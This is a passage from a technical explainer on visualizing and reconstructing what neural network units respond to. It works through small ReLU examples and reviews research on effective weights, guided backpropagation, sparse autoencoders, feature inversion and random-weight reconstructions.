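After training, the two inputs of each pair had positive weights on nearly the same set of units. For inputs 3 and 11, the set was units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. For inputs 9 and 13, it was units 0, 6, 8 and 14. Each unit belonged to several sets, and unit 4 responded to four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, but their sets share two units. When both inputs are on, they jointly activate only those two units, which produces a weak false signal. Another unit offsets this signal by responding to inputs 3 and 4 together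 and counting against "true" in the output.

These sets give a simple test of the active-weight sum. In this example, inputs 3 and 11 are on, only the units that count towards "true" are included, and each positive weight counts as 1 and every other weight as 0. Six units fire, so inputs 3 and 11 each get a sum of 6. Inputs 5 and 12 each get 3 because their set shares three of those units, and inputs 9 and 13 each get 2. The correct pair has the highest sums, even though a single firing unit, such as unit 4, is equally consistent with four pairs. Units that are ambiguous individually can therefore produce an informative sum if their sets differ enough. However, wrong pairs also get positive sums, which grow as the sets share more units.

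The network had 16 units for eight pairs, so it could have used a separate unit for each pair. Adler and colleagues suggest that training rarely finds that solution because many more solutions use overlapping sets of units. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from small networks with logical inputs, not photographs. But it suggests that a larger layer wouldn't necessarily give each unit a single meaning.

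### What silence conveys

The binary code also records which units stay silent. In the T layer, 160 of the 512 black-and-white images make both the top-row and middle-column units fire. The other two units are silent for only 36 of those 160 images, so their silence rules out more than three quarters of the candidates. The signed sum subtracts the silent units' pictures to use this information, but the subtraction damaged the T.

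Subtracting a silent unit's weights makes sense if silence means that the image is opposed to them. This is true for a unit without a bias, because its dot product with the image must be zero or negative, which is why subtraction helps in a layer of random weights. In the T layer, because of the bias, silence means only that w·x is at most 1.5. It is better to use this limit to rule out reconstructions than to subtract the weights. For example, it would rule out an I in favor of a T, because an I would have made the bottom-row unit fire.

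In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied what keeps units silent in networks trained on photographs. They point out that a ReLU discards how far below zero a unit's total is, so training doesn't favor strongly negative totals for their own sake. Negative weights prevent false firing. A banana detector, for instance, has to stay silent for a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved.

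Hamblin and colleagues looked for such cases by multiplying each activation in the preceding layer by the gradient of the unit's total with respect to that activation. They added up the positive and negative products separately to measure how much an image excites and inhibits the unit. They applied this to a curve detector in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. The image patches that had almost no effect on it were mostly plain areas of colour, and those that strongly inhibited it showed curves facing the opposite way. Images that they call maximally tense strongly excited and strongly inhibited the unit at the same time, in some cases because they contained both the preferred curve and an inhibiting one. The unit could be 0 in the binary code for any of these reasons, and the signed sum would subtract the same picture each time.

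In the first layer of InceptionV1, the images that most inhibit a unit look roughly like the images that most excite it, with the colours reversed. People in an experiment could predict one from the other in this layer, but not in later layers. A negative of a first-layer unit's picture is therefore a reasonable guide to what strongly inhibits it. However, the binary code doesn't show whether a silent unit was strongly inhibited or just not excited.

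Superposition makes inhibition harder to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs. With 12 hidden units, each output depended only on its own input, but with fewer units, irrelevant inputs both excited and inhibited an output, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, many units were strongly excited and inhibited by the same images, as superposition would predict. A negative weight may therefore cancel cross-talk rather than inhibit the response to something a person could see in the image.

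### Many dictionaries, one reconstruction

Even if a sum rebuilt every image perfectly despite these problems, the pictures in it might not be the network's features. For any two pictures P and X, the pictures P + X and P − X add up to 2P, which is P at double brightness. X could be a face or random speckle, and the sum would be the same.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, published in November, prove a precise version of this. They study sparse autoencoders that reconstruct a network's hidden activations by adding a few directions from a learned set, or dictionary. The reconstruction is a relative of the activation-weighted sum, with the decoder's directions in place of input weights. Let the data be multiples of a single direction v of length 1, choose any direction u of length 1 perpendicular to it, and choose any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees.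 The directions

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

each point partly away from v, but for a positive amount a of v, giving both a coefficient of a/(2 cos θ) cancels the u parts and leaves exactly av. The negatives of the two directions take care of negative amounts. Every choice of θ gives a different dictionary with zero error, so there are infinitely many. Two of them can also have almost nothing in common. If the second dictionary uses another perpendicular direction in place of u, the dot products between its directions and those of the first have a size of cos²θ, which is only 0.03 at 80 degrees.

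The proof covers only data along one direction. For data made of many features, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) find in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the equations for near-perfect reconstruction have many solutions when a dictionary has more entries than there are true features. In an artificial dataset with four known features, they show a dictionary that has almost zero reconstruction error even though its directions match none of the four features.

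Delisle and Tan also found this kind of ambiguity in trained networks, where a single direction often accounts for most of the variation. They trained sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, a language model, varying only the random starting point and the order of the training data. On average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The proof suggests why removing a feature can do so much damage. At 80 degrees, removing one of the two directions leaves a squared error about eight times as large as removing both, because nothing then cancels the other direction's u part.

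In DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, one direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the activations for image patches. The sparse autoencoders left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but they failed to explain 34% of the variance outside that direction. A dominant shared component can thus hide poor reconstruction of the differences between patches.

A different training objective can make the choice of dictionary less arbitrary. The coefficients on the two slanted directions add up to a/cos θ, while v alone needs only a, so a penalty on the size of the coefficients favours v. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, too little to distinguish the stable dictionaries from the unstable ones.

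## Carrying the sum back through several layers

Every sum so far has added pictures from a first layer, where each weight belongs to a pixel. A second-layer unit takes its inputs from first-layer units. Suppose the four units of the T layer feed one further ReLU unit, the T unit, with weights of 1 on the top-row and middle-column units, −1 on the left-column and bottom-row units, and no bias. The T unit responds strongly to a T, and less strongly if the image also has a left or bottom edge. Its weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), belong to first-layer units rather than pixels, so arranging them on a grid doesn't produce a picture of a T.

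Convolutional networks have the same problem, but with many more numbers. *Visualizing Weights* suggests compressing a deeper unit's many input channels to three and showing them as red, green and blue. The picture shows whether the weights have a regular spatial layout, but each colour stands for a mixture of channels, so it still doesn't show what the unit responds to in the image.

### Effective weights

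The solution is to replace each first-layer unit with its own picture. Given the T, the top-row and middle-column units have activations of 1.5 each, so the T unit's total is 3. A small change to a pixel can affect this total only through those two units, because the other two stay silent. Multiplying the pictures of the firing units by the T unit's weights on them, and adding, gives

1 × (top row) + 1 × (middle column) = (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0)

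These are the T unit's effective weights for this image. In general, if vₖ is the deeper unit's weight on first-layer unit k, the effective weights are

E(x) = v₁s₁w₁ + v₂s₂w₂ + … + vₘsₘwₘ

The active-weight sum is the special case in which every v is 1.

A capital I, (1, 1, 1; 0, 1, 0; 1, 1, 1), makes all four first-layer units fire, with activations of 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The T unit still fires, with a total of 1, but its effective weights are now (0, 2, 1; −1, 1, 0; −2, 0, −1). The negative weights mean that more ink in the bottom corners would lower the total. For the T, those weights were zero because the left-column and bottom-row units were too far below their thresholds for a small change to matter.

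As with the active-weight sum, the dot product with the image gives the response without the biases. For the T, the dot product is 6 and the biases of the two firing units add −3, for a total of 3. For the I, the dot product is 1 and the biases cancel.

With more layers, the calculation runs backwards one layer at a time. It starts with a 1 at the chosen unit and multiplies it by the unit's weights, which gives one number for every unit in the layer below. It then sets the numbers for silent units to zero, multiplies the rest by those units' weights, and continues down to the pixels. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) describes the same calculation as a sum over paths. Each path runs from a pixel through one unit in every layer, and contributes the product of its weights if all those units fire. The bottom-left pixel has two paths to the T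 unit, one through the left column and one through the bottom row. Both paths pass through a silent unit when the image is the T, but not when it is the I, so the pixel's effective weight is 0 for the T and −2 for the I.

The image for a whole deep layer is the sum of its units' effective weights, each multiplied by the unit's activation. Effective weights replace the first-layer weights, but the sum is still the gradient of half the sum of the layer's squared activations.

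In a ReLU network, effective weights and gradients are the same. Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that they differ for smoother activation functions. The SiLU, for example, outputs zσ(z), so σ(z) acts as a partly open gate. At z = 2 the gate is 0.88, but the slope of the output is 1.09, because raising z also opens the gate a little further. Satkiewicz and colleagues call the picture made with the gates held fixed the pullback.

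### Ignoring which units are on

A simpler method multiplies the weight matrices together and ignores the code, so for the T unit it always gives (0, 2, 1; −1, 1, 0; −2, 0, −1). This result is right for the I but wrong for the T.

In *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) used this method on a stack of three restricted Boltzmann machines trained on MNIST, with 500, 500 and 2,000 hidden units. They drew each second-layer unit as an average of the first-layer pictures, weighted by the unit's connections to them, and did the same for the third layer. The first-layer pictures showed blobs and small strokes, while the deeper ones included edges and digit shapes. This apparent progress from parts to wholes may be misleading, because a digit shape in such a picture could combine strokes that no single image would activate together.

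Vaila, Chiasson and Saxena (2019), in *Deep Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks for Image Classification*, did something similar with a network whose units send brief pulses, or spikes. For each of 500 second-layer features, they placed copies of the first-layer kernels (5 by 5 pixel pictures of weights) at the positions the feature connects to, multiplied each copy by its connection weight, and added the copies where they overlapped. The resulting pictures, each 14 by 14 pixels, looked like large parts of digits. Each picture includes every kernel that could contribute, but a unit may reach its threshold with only some of them. The pictures therefore can't establish Vaila and colleagues' claim that a unit spikes when it detects its feature in the image.

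The method can also hide a unit's function completely. Take two pixels and two first-layer units without biases, one with weights (1, −1) and the other with (−1, 1). A second-layer unit that adds their activations responds whenever the pixels differ in brightness. Multiplying the weights gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), a blank picture. The effective weights are (1, −1) if the first pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) if the second is.

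*Visualizing Weights* reports a real case of cancellation in InceptionV1, where some units detect boundaries between finely and coarsely textured areas, whichever side the fine texture is on. The two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so the units appear not to depend on fine texture at all. The article uses multiplied weights anyway, because they can reveal a simple structure spread over many connections. For example, one unit takes its input from several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and it becomes clear only after multiplication that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre. For units such as the boundary detectors, the article suggests taking the gradient for a particular image, which depends on the code.

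### Three rules for passing a ReLU

Papers from 2013 and 2014 on visualizing deep units used three different rules for passing a number back through a ReLU. Let z be the unit's total when the network processed the image, and let g be the number arriving from the layer above.

- The plain gradient passes g on if z is positive.
- The deconvolutional network passes g on if g itself is positive, whatever z was.
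- Guided backpropagation, the latest of the three, passes g on only if both are positive.

The table shows them applied to the T unit. In each case the four first-layer units receive 1, 1, −1 and −1.

| Input | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) |
| Top bar only | (1, 1, 1; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) |
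| Capital I | (0, 2, 1; −1, 1, 0; −2, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) |

The deconvolutional network produces the same T every time, including a stem when the image has only a bar. Guided backpropagation omits the stem when the image lacks one, but for the I it also omits everything that counts against a T, so the picture doesn't show why the unit responds only a third as strongly to an I. Only the plain gradient gives the effective weights. The dot product of the T picture with the I, plus the biases of the top-row and middle-column units, is 3, but the T unit's total for the I is 1.

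Zeiler and Fergus (2013) justified their rule in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by arguing that, because activations after a ReLU are never negative, a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Their pictures do depend on the input, because their network also has max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. They recorded the position of each maximum and sent the signal back there. They say these positions are why the pictures resemble pieces of the original photographs. In a network without pooling, like the one with the T unit, the input would affect only the overall brightness of the reconstruction, since their method starts from the unit's activation instead of from 1.

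The method was applied to an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, one activation at a time, to picture each feature's nine strongest responses in the validation photographs. The pictures for second-layer features showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. Those for the third layer showed textures such as mesh, those for the fourth showed dog faces and birds' legs, and those for the fifth showed whole objects in various poses. One fifth-layer feature responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

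Two pieces of evidence suggest that these pictures are informative. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test photographs, and the feature's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the picture. This is stronger evidence for the picture's location than for its details. The pictures also helped them improve a network. In an earlier ImageNet classifier, second-layer pictures contained artefacts that they traced to the first layer moving its window four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the window from 11 pixels across to 7, and the new network classified better.

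### DeepDream as repeated steps

DeepDream uses the plain gradient again. For a deeper layer of a ReLU network, each step of Google's version computes the activation-weighted sum with effective weights and adds a multiple of it to the image. This changes the image's code, so the effective weights change before the next step.

The T unit alone is enough to show the process. The process starts with the I. Each step adds 0.1 times the unit's activation times its effective weights to the image, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1.

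| Step | T unit's activation | Bottom-left pixel | Bottom-right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.275 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.255 |

The I loses its bottom bar and becomes a T. With just a first layer, the steps could only add ink, because that layer's weights are never negative here, but a deeper unit can also remove ink. The process stops after four steps with a faint mark left in the bottom-right corner. The bottom-row unit is no longer active by then, so the mark doesn't affect the T unit.

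For a layer with many units, each step adds all their effective weights, scaled by each unit's activation. A unit that responds three times as strongly as another has three times the influence on the next step, which tends to widen the difference between them. This explains how the bird emerged from the cloud. The final image shows the result of amplifying the layer's strongest responses, so it is a poor guide to what was in the original photograph.

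### Softened gates

DeepDream could not have turned a lone top bar into a T, because the middle-column unit is inactive for the bar and the effective weights on the stem are therefore zero. Satkiewicz and colleagues consider this a fault in the usual pictures. When a feature is only partly present in an image, a ReLU can remove some of its parts from the gradient, even if they were only just below threshold. A slightly different image could bring those parts back, so the picture can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs.

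Their remedy is to soften the gates on the way back while leaving the forward calculation, and so the network's answers, unchanged. In place of 1 or 0, a ReLU unit with total z passes on the fraction

Φ(z/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. If the totals for similar images vary around z in a bell curve of width τ, this fraction is the share of those images for which the unit fires. The softened picture is then roughly the average of the effective weights over similar images, provided the units' totals vary independently of one another. Max pooling gets the same treatment, with near-winners receiving a share of the signal.

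With τ = 0.6, the value they use, the gates of the four first-layer units for the top bar are 0.99, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.01. The softened picture has a faint stem of about 0.2, compared with 0 for the plain gradient and 1 for the deconvolutional network. Their second tool, PullbackAscent, normally takes five steps in the direction of such pictures. Adding half the softened picture to the bar at each step, while keeping pixels between 0 and 1, makes the middle-column unit begin to fire after two steps and produces a complete T after five.

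The same thing happens with photographs. With "ostrich" as the target, ten steps produced recognisable necks, eyes and beaks in photographs without an ostrich. Ordinary gradient ascent with the same settings mostly produced noise. The pictures show what would raise the network's "ostrich" score, so someone who took them to show what was in the photograph would wrongly conclude that it contained birds.

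Satkiewicz and colleagues tested pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with three classifiers: ResNet50 and VGG11, which are convolutional, and PVT, a transformer, which uses attention to compare parts of an image with one another. They replaced gradients with softened pullbacks in four methods: a single backward pass, ascent, and two kinds of averaging over noisy copies. All four methods draw the score of a label rather than a hidden layer, so the results are for a method related to the activation-weighted sum, not for the sum itself. Three classifiers, four methods and five measures gave 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better than gradients in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were unclear.

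The clearest gains were in infidelity, which measures how badly a picture predicts the change in score when patches of the image change. Pullbacks lowered it in all 12 comparisons. For ResNet50, it fell from 83.3 to 6.0 with a single backward pass and from 29.5 to 5.4 with ascent. On mosaics of several photographs, pullbacks also put more of the picture on the correct object in all 12 comparisons, though the gain was sometimes very small (from 0.551 to 0.554 for ascent on PVT).

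Five of the seven losses were on monotonicity correlation, which measures whether disturbing the pixels marked most strongly in a picture also changes the score most. Three of those were on PVT and two on VGG11. The other two losses were on ResNet50, where the regions marked by one averaging method matched the score changes less closely, and on PVT, where the single backward pass produced a less stable picture.

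A sixth measure, which Satkiewicz and colleagues left out of the count, compares the picture for the correct label with the picture for a random other label. Ideally the two have little in common. For ascent on ResNet50, the average correlation between them was 0.002 with gradients and 0.212 with pullbacks, and the other two networks showed the same tendency. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the labels share visual features. This is plausible, but the correlation could also mean that part of each picture has little to do with the label. Comparing the trained network with one whose weights are random would help to separate these explanations, but none of the six measures does this.

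For ResNet50 and VGG11, pullbacks without softening are gradients, so all of the improvement comes from the softening. The experimenter chooses how much to soften. Halving τ to 0.3 raised ResNet50's infidelity for a single backward pass from 6.0 to 25.5. A softened picture may well be more useful than the effective weights, but it no longer shows the map that the network applied to that image.

### Networks built for alignment

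In a B-cos network, the effective weights resemble the input by design. Moritz Böhle and colleagues changed what each unit computes. Its weights ŵ always have length 1, it has no bias, and its output is

|cos θ|^(B−1) × (ŵ·x)

where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1 this is an ordinary dot product. With B = 2, the extra factor penalises poor alignment. For inputs of length 1, cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 in an ordinary unit but 0.81 and 0.09 in a B-cos unit, so a threefold difference becomes ninefold.

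Training rewards a high score for the correct label, and a B-cos network can produce one only by aligning its weights with the input in layer after layer. For any particular image, the effective weights of the whole network are again a product of matrices, and after training they tend to look like the parts of the image that support the label. The networks also take six numbers per pixel as input, the usual three color values and 1 minus each of them, so that dark areas can match positive weights too.

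These pictures are faithful because, without biases, the effective weights account for the entire score. But they are evidence only about networks with this special rule. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that their results show meaningful alignment between weights and inputs in standard networks. In the two convolutional networks, however, that alignment became visible only after the researchers softened the gates.

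### A backward signal is not an estimate

All these methods carry numbers back through the same weights used in the forward calculation. Shu (2026) objects in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that this doesn't undo that calculation. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of two pixels, with weights of 10 and 0.1. The image (1, 1) gives activations of 10 and 0.1. Carrying them back multiplies by the weights again and gives 100 and 0.01, whereas dividing by the weights would recover the image. The backward signal exaggerates whatever the layer amplified, and each further layer can make the distortion worse.

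Shu's method repairs the signal at selected layers on the way down. First it runs many images through the network and records, at each of these layers, both the backward signal R and the true activations H. It then fits the matrix that best predicts the second from the first:

G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹

S_HR contains the average products of activations and signals, S_RR contains the average products of signals with each other, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. In the two-pixel example, the fitted factors would be close to 0.01 and 100, which turn (100, 0.01) back into (1, 1). This resembles Haufe's correction, which also relies on covariances. For images, Shu fits a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, so coarse and fine detail receive different corrections.

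A second fitted matrix corrects the error left by the first. The method sends the repaired estimate forward again through a linear version of the local part of the network and compares the result with the activations it started from. It then passes the difference back and uses the second matrix to predict the remaining error. The final estimate for one layer becomes the starting point for the layer below, until the process reaches the pixels. The fitting used 4,096 training photographs for most networks. Reconstructing a new image requires no further fitting and no search for a matching image.

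Shu measured the cosine between each of 1,024 other ImageNet photographs and the resulting image, where 1 is a perfect match apart from contrast.

| Network | First repair only | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.734 | 0.845 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.312 | 0.702 |
| Swin-T | 0.178 | 0.504 |

Without any repair, the cosine with the photograph was 0.0002 for ResNet18. ResNet18 is a ReLU network, so its unrepaired signal is the deep activation-weighted sum times a constant. In this trained classifier, therefore, the sum had almost no overall resemblance to the photograph. A single matrix fitted to map the deep layer directly to the pixels reached only 0.072, so repairing the signal layer by layer matters.

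The backward pass through ResNet18 uses the activations of the deep layer and the local linear maps along the way. The maps depend on which units in the earlier layers fired. In a swap experiment, Shu took the activations from one photograph, A, and the maps from another, B. The resulting image had a cosine of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A, so nearly everything recognisable in it came from the maps. The 0.938 therefore does not show that the deep layer retains nearly the whole photograph.

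This fits the small example, where the T unit had the same weights throughout and the first layer's code determined the picture. It is also a reason for caution with every method that uses effective weights, because the photograph affects the gates in each layer. Shu acknowledges this, defines the result as depending on both ingredients, and says that resemblance to the photograph is not the test of a correct picture. In the two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin-T, the deep activations had more influence, but the image still depended mostly on the source of the maps.

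Two other controls are less informative. Setting the deep activations to zero gives a blank image, so the method adds no fixed template, but the formulas guarantee this because the repairs have no constant term. Selecting different channels of the deep layer gives different images, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.497 in ResNet18, 0.230 in ViT-B/32 and 0.099 in Swin-T. The choice of channel therefore affects the image least in ResNet18. The repairs also add general information about photographs. When they were fitted on 512 photographs instead of 4,096, the cosine for ViT-B/32 dropped from 0.702 to 0.129.

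Shu also tested whether the network uses the features being drawn, with three networks trained to name bird species and 16 correctly classified photographs for each. At four depths in each network, Shu ranked the channels by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much each one supports the predicted species. Shu then replaced the top 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels with their average values and measured how much the predicted species' lead shrank. In all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size, the lead shrank more than it did with random groups matched to the top ones. Setting the channels to zero instead gave the same result in all 48.

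This is good evidence that the chosen channels matter to the answer, but it is not evidence that their pictures show what matters. The channels were chosen by activation times gradient, which already roughly predicts the effect of removing a channel, and the pictures played no part in the choice. Shu treats the picture as a description and the ablation as a separate test of the same channels.

Shu ran a further experiment on ViT-B/32, a network that divides the photograph into 49 patches and keeps a list of activations for each. Shu drew every patch's activations at several depths. At layer 2, an average of 41.7% of each drawing's strength lay within the patch it came from. By layer 14 this had fallen to 6.5%, with the rest spread over the photograph. Shu then set each patch's activations to zero. At layer 14 this had no effect on the network's answer, because the final classifier uses only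 a separate summary list, yet all 49 patches at that layer still yielded pictures.

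## What an untrained network shows

Reconstructing the image with an untrained network tests the third premise, that the picture reflects what the network learned. A layer usually starts with random weights, so before training every unit's picture is just speckle. The sum of the firing units' pictures can still resemble the input.

### How speckle adds up to an image

A two-pixel example shows why, because both an image and a unit's weights can be drawn as arrows on a page. Suppose there are eight units without biases, whose arrows have equal lengths and point 45 degrees apart, and an image whose arrow points at 10 degrees. A unit fires if its arrow lies within 90 degrees of the image's, so the units at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees fire. Their arrows add up to one that points at 22.5 degrees, the middle of the range from 0 to 45 degrees in which every image activates these same four units. If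 each arrow is first multiplied by its unit's activation, the sum points at exactly 10 degrees. Even though the arrows weren't chosen to suit the image, the sum is roughly right because it includes only arrows on the image's side.

The same thing happens with d pixels and n units whose weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Let u be the image scaled to length 1, and split each unit's weights into a part along the image and a part perpendicular to it:

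wₖ = gₖu + vₖ

gₖ measures the component of the weights in the direction of the image. Without a bias, the unit fires exactly when gₖ is positive. For Gaussian weights, gₖ is independent of the perpendicular part vₖ, so whether the unit fires is also independent of vₖ. When the weights of the active units are summed, the components along the image accumulate because they are all positive, while the perpendicular parts point in all directions and mostly cancel.

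If silent units count as zero, the average lean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the sum has a length of about n/√(2π) along the image. About n/2 units fire, and each adds a random amount of variance 1 in each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions. The squared length of the speckle is therefore about (d − 1)n/2. The cosine between the active-weight sum and the image is then approximately

1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/n)

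The same steps give 1/√(1 + 2(d − 1)/n) for the activation-weighted sum and 1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n)) for the signed sum. For images the size of an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, the values are:

| Random units | Active-weight sum | Activation-weighted sum | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The 500-unit sum has a cosine of 0.41 with the image, so only 17% of its squared length lies along the image, and the rest is speckle. The digit can still be visible because its ink is concentrated in a few pixels, while the speckle is spread over all 784. For a digit with 100 fully inked pixels, 500 units put the ink about 1.3 standard deviations above the speckle, so a viewer could probably make out a grainy digit. With 5,000 units the ink is 4 standard deviations above it, and the digit is easy to see. The sum also resembles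 its own input more than it resembles other digits. Two different MNIST digits have a cosine of roughly 0.4 with each other, because both have ink in the middle, so the 500-unit sum would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with an unrelated digit.

The signed sum with n units does as well as the active-weight sum with 2n units. Without a bias, an inactive unit's weight vector has a negative dot product with the image, so subtracting it helps as much as adding an active unit's weight vector.

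Activations help for a different reason, by reducing the contribution of units that barely fire. The weights of these units are almost perpendicular to the image, so they add speckle and hardly any signal. The active-weight sum, which counts them fully, needs about 1.57 times as many units as the activation-weighted sum to reach the same cosine. In this layer, though, knowing which units are silent improves the reconstruction more than knowing how strongly the others fire.

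A negative bias narrows the gap between the two sums. When all 500 units have a bias that lets only 27% of them fire, the active-weight sum improves from 0.41 to 0.45, because the units that barely leaned towards the image no longer fire. The signed sum falls from 0.54 to 0.47, because many silent units now lean slightly towards the image and subtracting their weights makes the reconstruction worse, as it did in the T layer.

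### One bit per unit

The signed sum has a close counterpart in one-bit compressed sensing, a problem in signal processing. A device measures random weighted sums of a signal but records only whether each is positive or negative, and the task is to recover the signal from those signs. Plan and Vershynin (2011) credit Boufounos and Baraniuk with introducing the problem, and prove in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* that one bit per measurement is enough to recover a signal with few non-zero entries.

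A year later, Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, gave a simpler method. Write yₖ for +1 if unit k fires and −1 if it doesn't. Among all the images x′ in some set of candidates, the method picks the one with the largest value of

y₁(w₁·x′) + y₂(w₂·x′) + … + yₙ(wₙ·x′)

This is the dot product of x′ with the signed sum. If the candidates are all images of length 1 or less, the one with the largest dot product is the signed sum scaled to length 1. So the signed sum is a sensible estimate when we have no prior knowledge of the image.

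If we know that the image has ink on only q of its d pixels, we can restrict the candidates to mostly black images. In practice, this means setting the weak values of the signed sum to zero and shrinking the others, which removes much of the speckle. The number of units needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to q log(2d/q) instead of d. This improvement comes from our prior knowledge that digits are mostly black, not from the network.

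Plan and Vershynin show that the method works even if each sign is wrong with a probability just under one half, provided there are enough measurements. It can't recover overall contrast, because the signs don't depend on it. The weights also need to vary continuously. If every weight is +1 or −1, the images (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, 0.5, 0, …) produce the same sign in every unit, however many units there are, because the first pixel always outweighs the second.

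### Running random weights backwards

The calculation so far starts with an image, computes the hidden units' activations, and reconstructs an image from them. The proof by Arora and colleagues instead starts with a layer's activations, uses the layer's weights to generate an image, and then computes the activations from that image.

Suppose 30 units in a layer with random weights on 784 pixels have an activation of 1 and the rest have an activation of 0. The image is the sum of the 30 units' weights. When the layer processes this image, each of the 30 units receives the dot product of its weights with themselves, which is about 784, plus the dot products of its weights with those of the other 29 units. These other dot products are as often negative as positive, and their sum typically has a size of about 150. The inactive units receive only cross-talk of about this size. With a bias of −450,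 the ReLU sets nearly all of them to zero, while the totals for the original 30 stay clearly positive.

The proof assumes that the weights are independent Gaussian numbers and that the starting activations are non-negative, with at most k of them above zero and none much larger than the rest. It also assumes that the drawn picture has about t non-zero values left after a ReLU and the random erasure of some pixels, where t lies between k and k². The squared error in the recovered activations is then at most about k/t of their squared length, apart from logarithmic factors. Arora and colleagues proved weaker versions for two and three layers, and found by experiment that the round trip works for up to six.

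The weights of a trained network can still resemble random ones. After 60,000 training steps, the weights in the second fully connected layer of AlexNet fitted a Gaussian curve. The singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, were also distributed much as in a random matrix. The theory allows nearly the same bias for every unit, and five of the seven hidden layers checked came close to that.

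This is decent evidence about the bulk of the weights in one deep layer, but weaker evidence about the first layer, whose weights are the ones we can draw. A histogram is also a weak test, since scrambling weights that form neat pen strokes would leave their histogram unchanged. The singular values are a better test, but a modest number of learned directions could sit among thousands of random-looking ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) later found a clearer difference from randomness in VGG-16, where the units' weight vectors overlapped more and varied more in length in the trained network than in an untrained copy.

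Arora and colleagues also printed pictures generated by their classifier before and after training, next to the original photographs. They say training seems to improve the pictures. This is the right comparison, but they made it by eye and on a handful of images.

### The same picture for every class

The random-weight result most affected methods for explaining deep classifiers. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) asked why guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network produce such clear images, yet produce almost the same image for every class they are supposed to explain.

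The analysis starts with a network that has one convolutional layer of random weights and a random weight v from each unit to each class score. The plain gradient of a class score is the sum, over all firing units, of v times the unit's weights. The weights of every firing unit point partly towards the image, but about half of these units have a negative v, so the contributions cancel and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation drops the units with negative v, so the remaining contributions add up and the image appears. Each class has its own random half of units with positive v, but any such half reconstructs the image, so the picture is the same for all classes.

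The active-weight sum multiplies every firing unit's weights by +1, so their leanings toward the image don't cancel either. Nie and colleagues prove the key step directly for this sum, showing that, on average over random weights, a firing unit's weights point along the patch of image it covers.

The quality of the reconstruction depends heavily on the size of the patch each hidden unit covers. In the random convolutional network, each of the 256 filters covered 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. In a random network whose 4,096 hidden units each covered the whole photograph, or 150,528 numbers, it produced noise. By the formula above, an active-weight sum over those 4,096 units would have a cosine of only 0.09 with the photograph. Even 70,000 units that each covered a whole photograph, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, gave a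 worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Without biases, a patch of dim wall and an equally plain patch of bright sky have the same binary code, so the active-weight sum of a random convolutional layer reconstructs them with equal brightness. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that all patches have the same length. The activation-weighted sum doesn't need that assumption, because a brighter patch produces proportionally larger activations.

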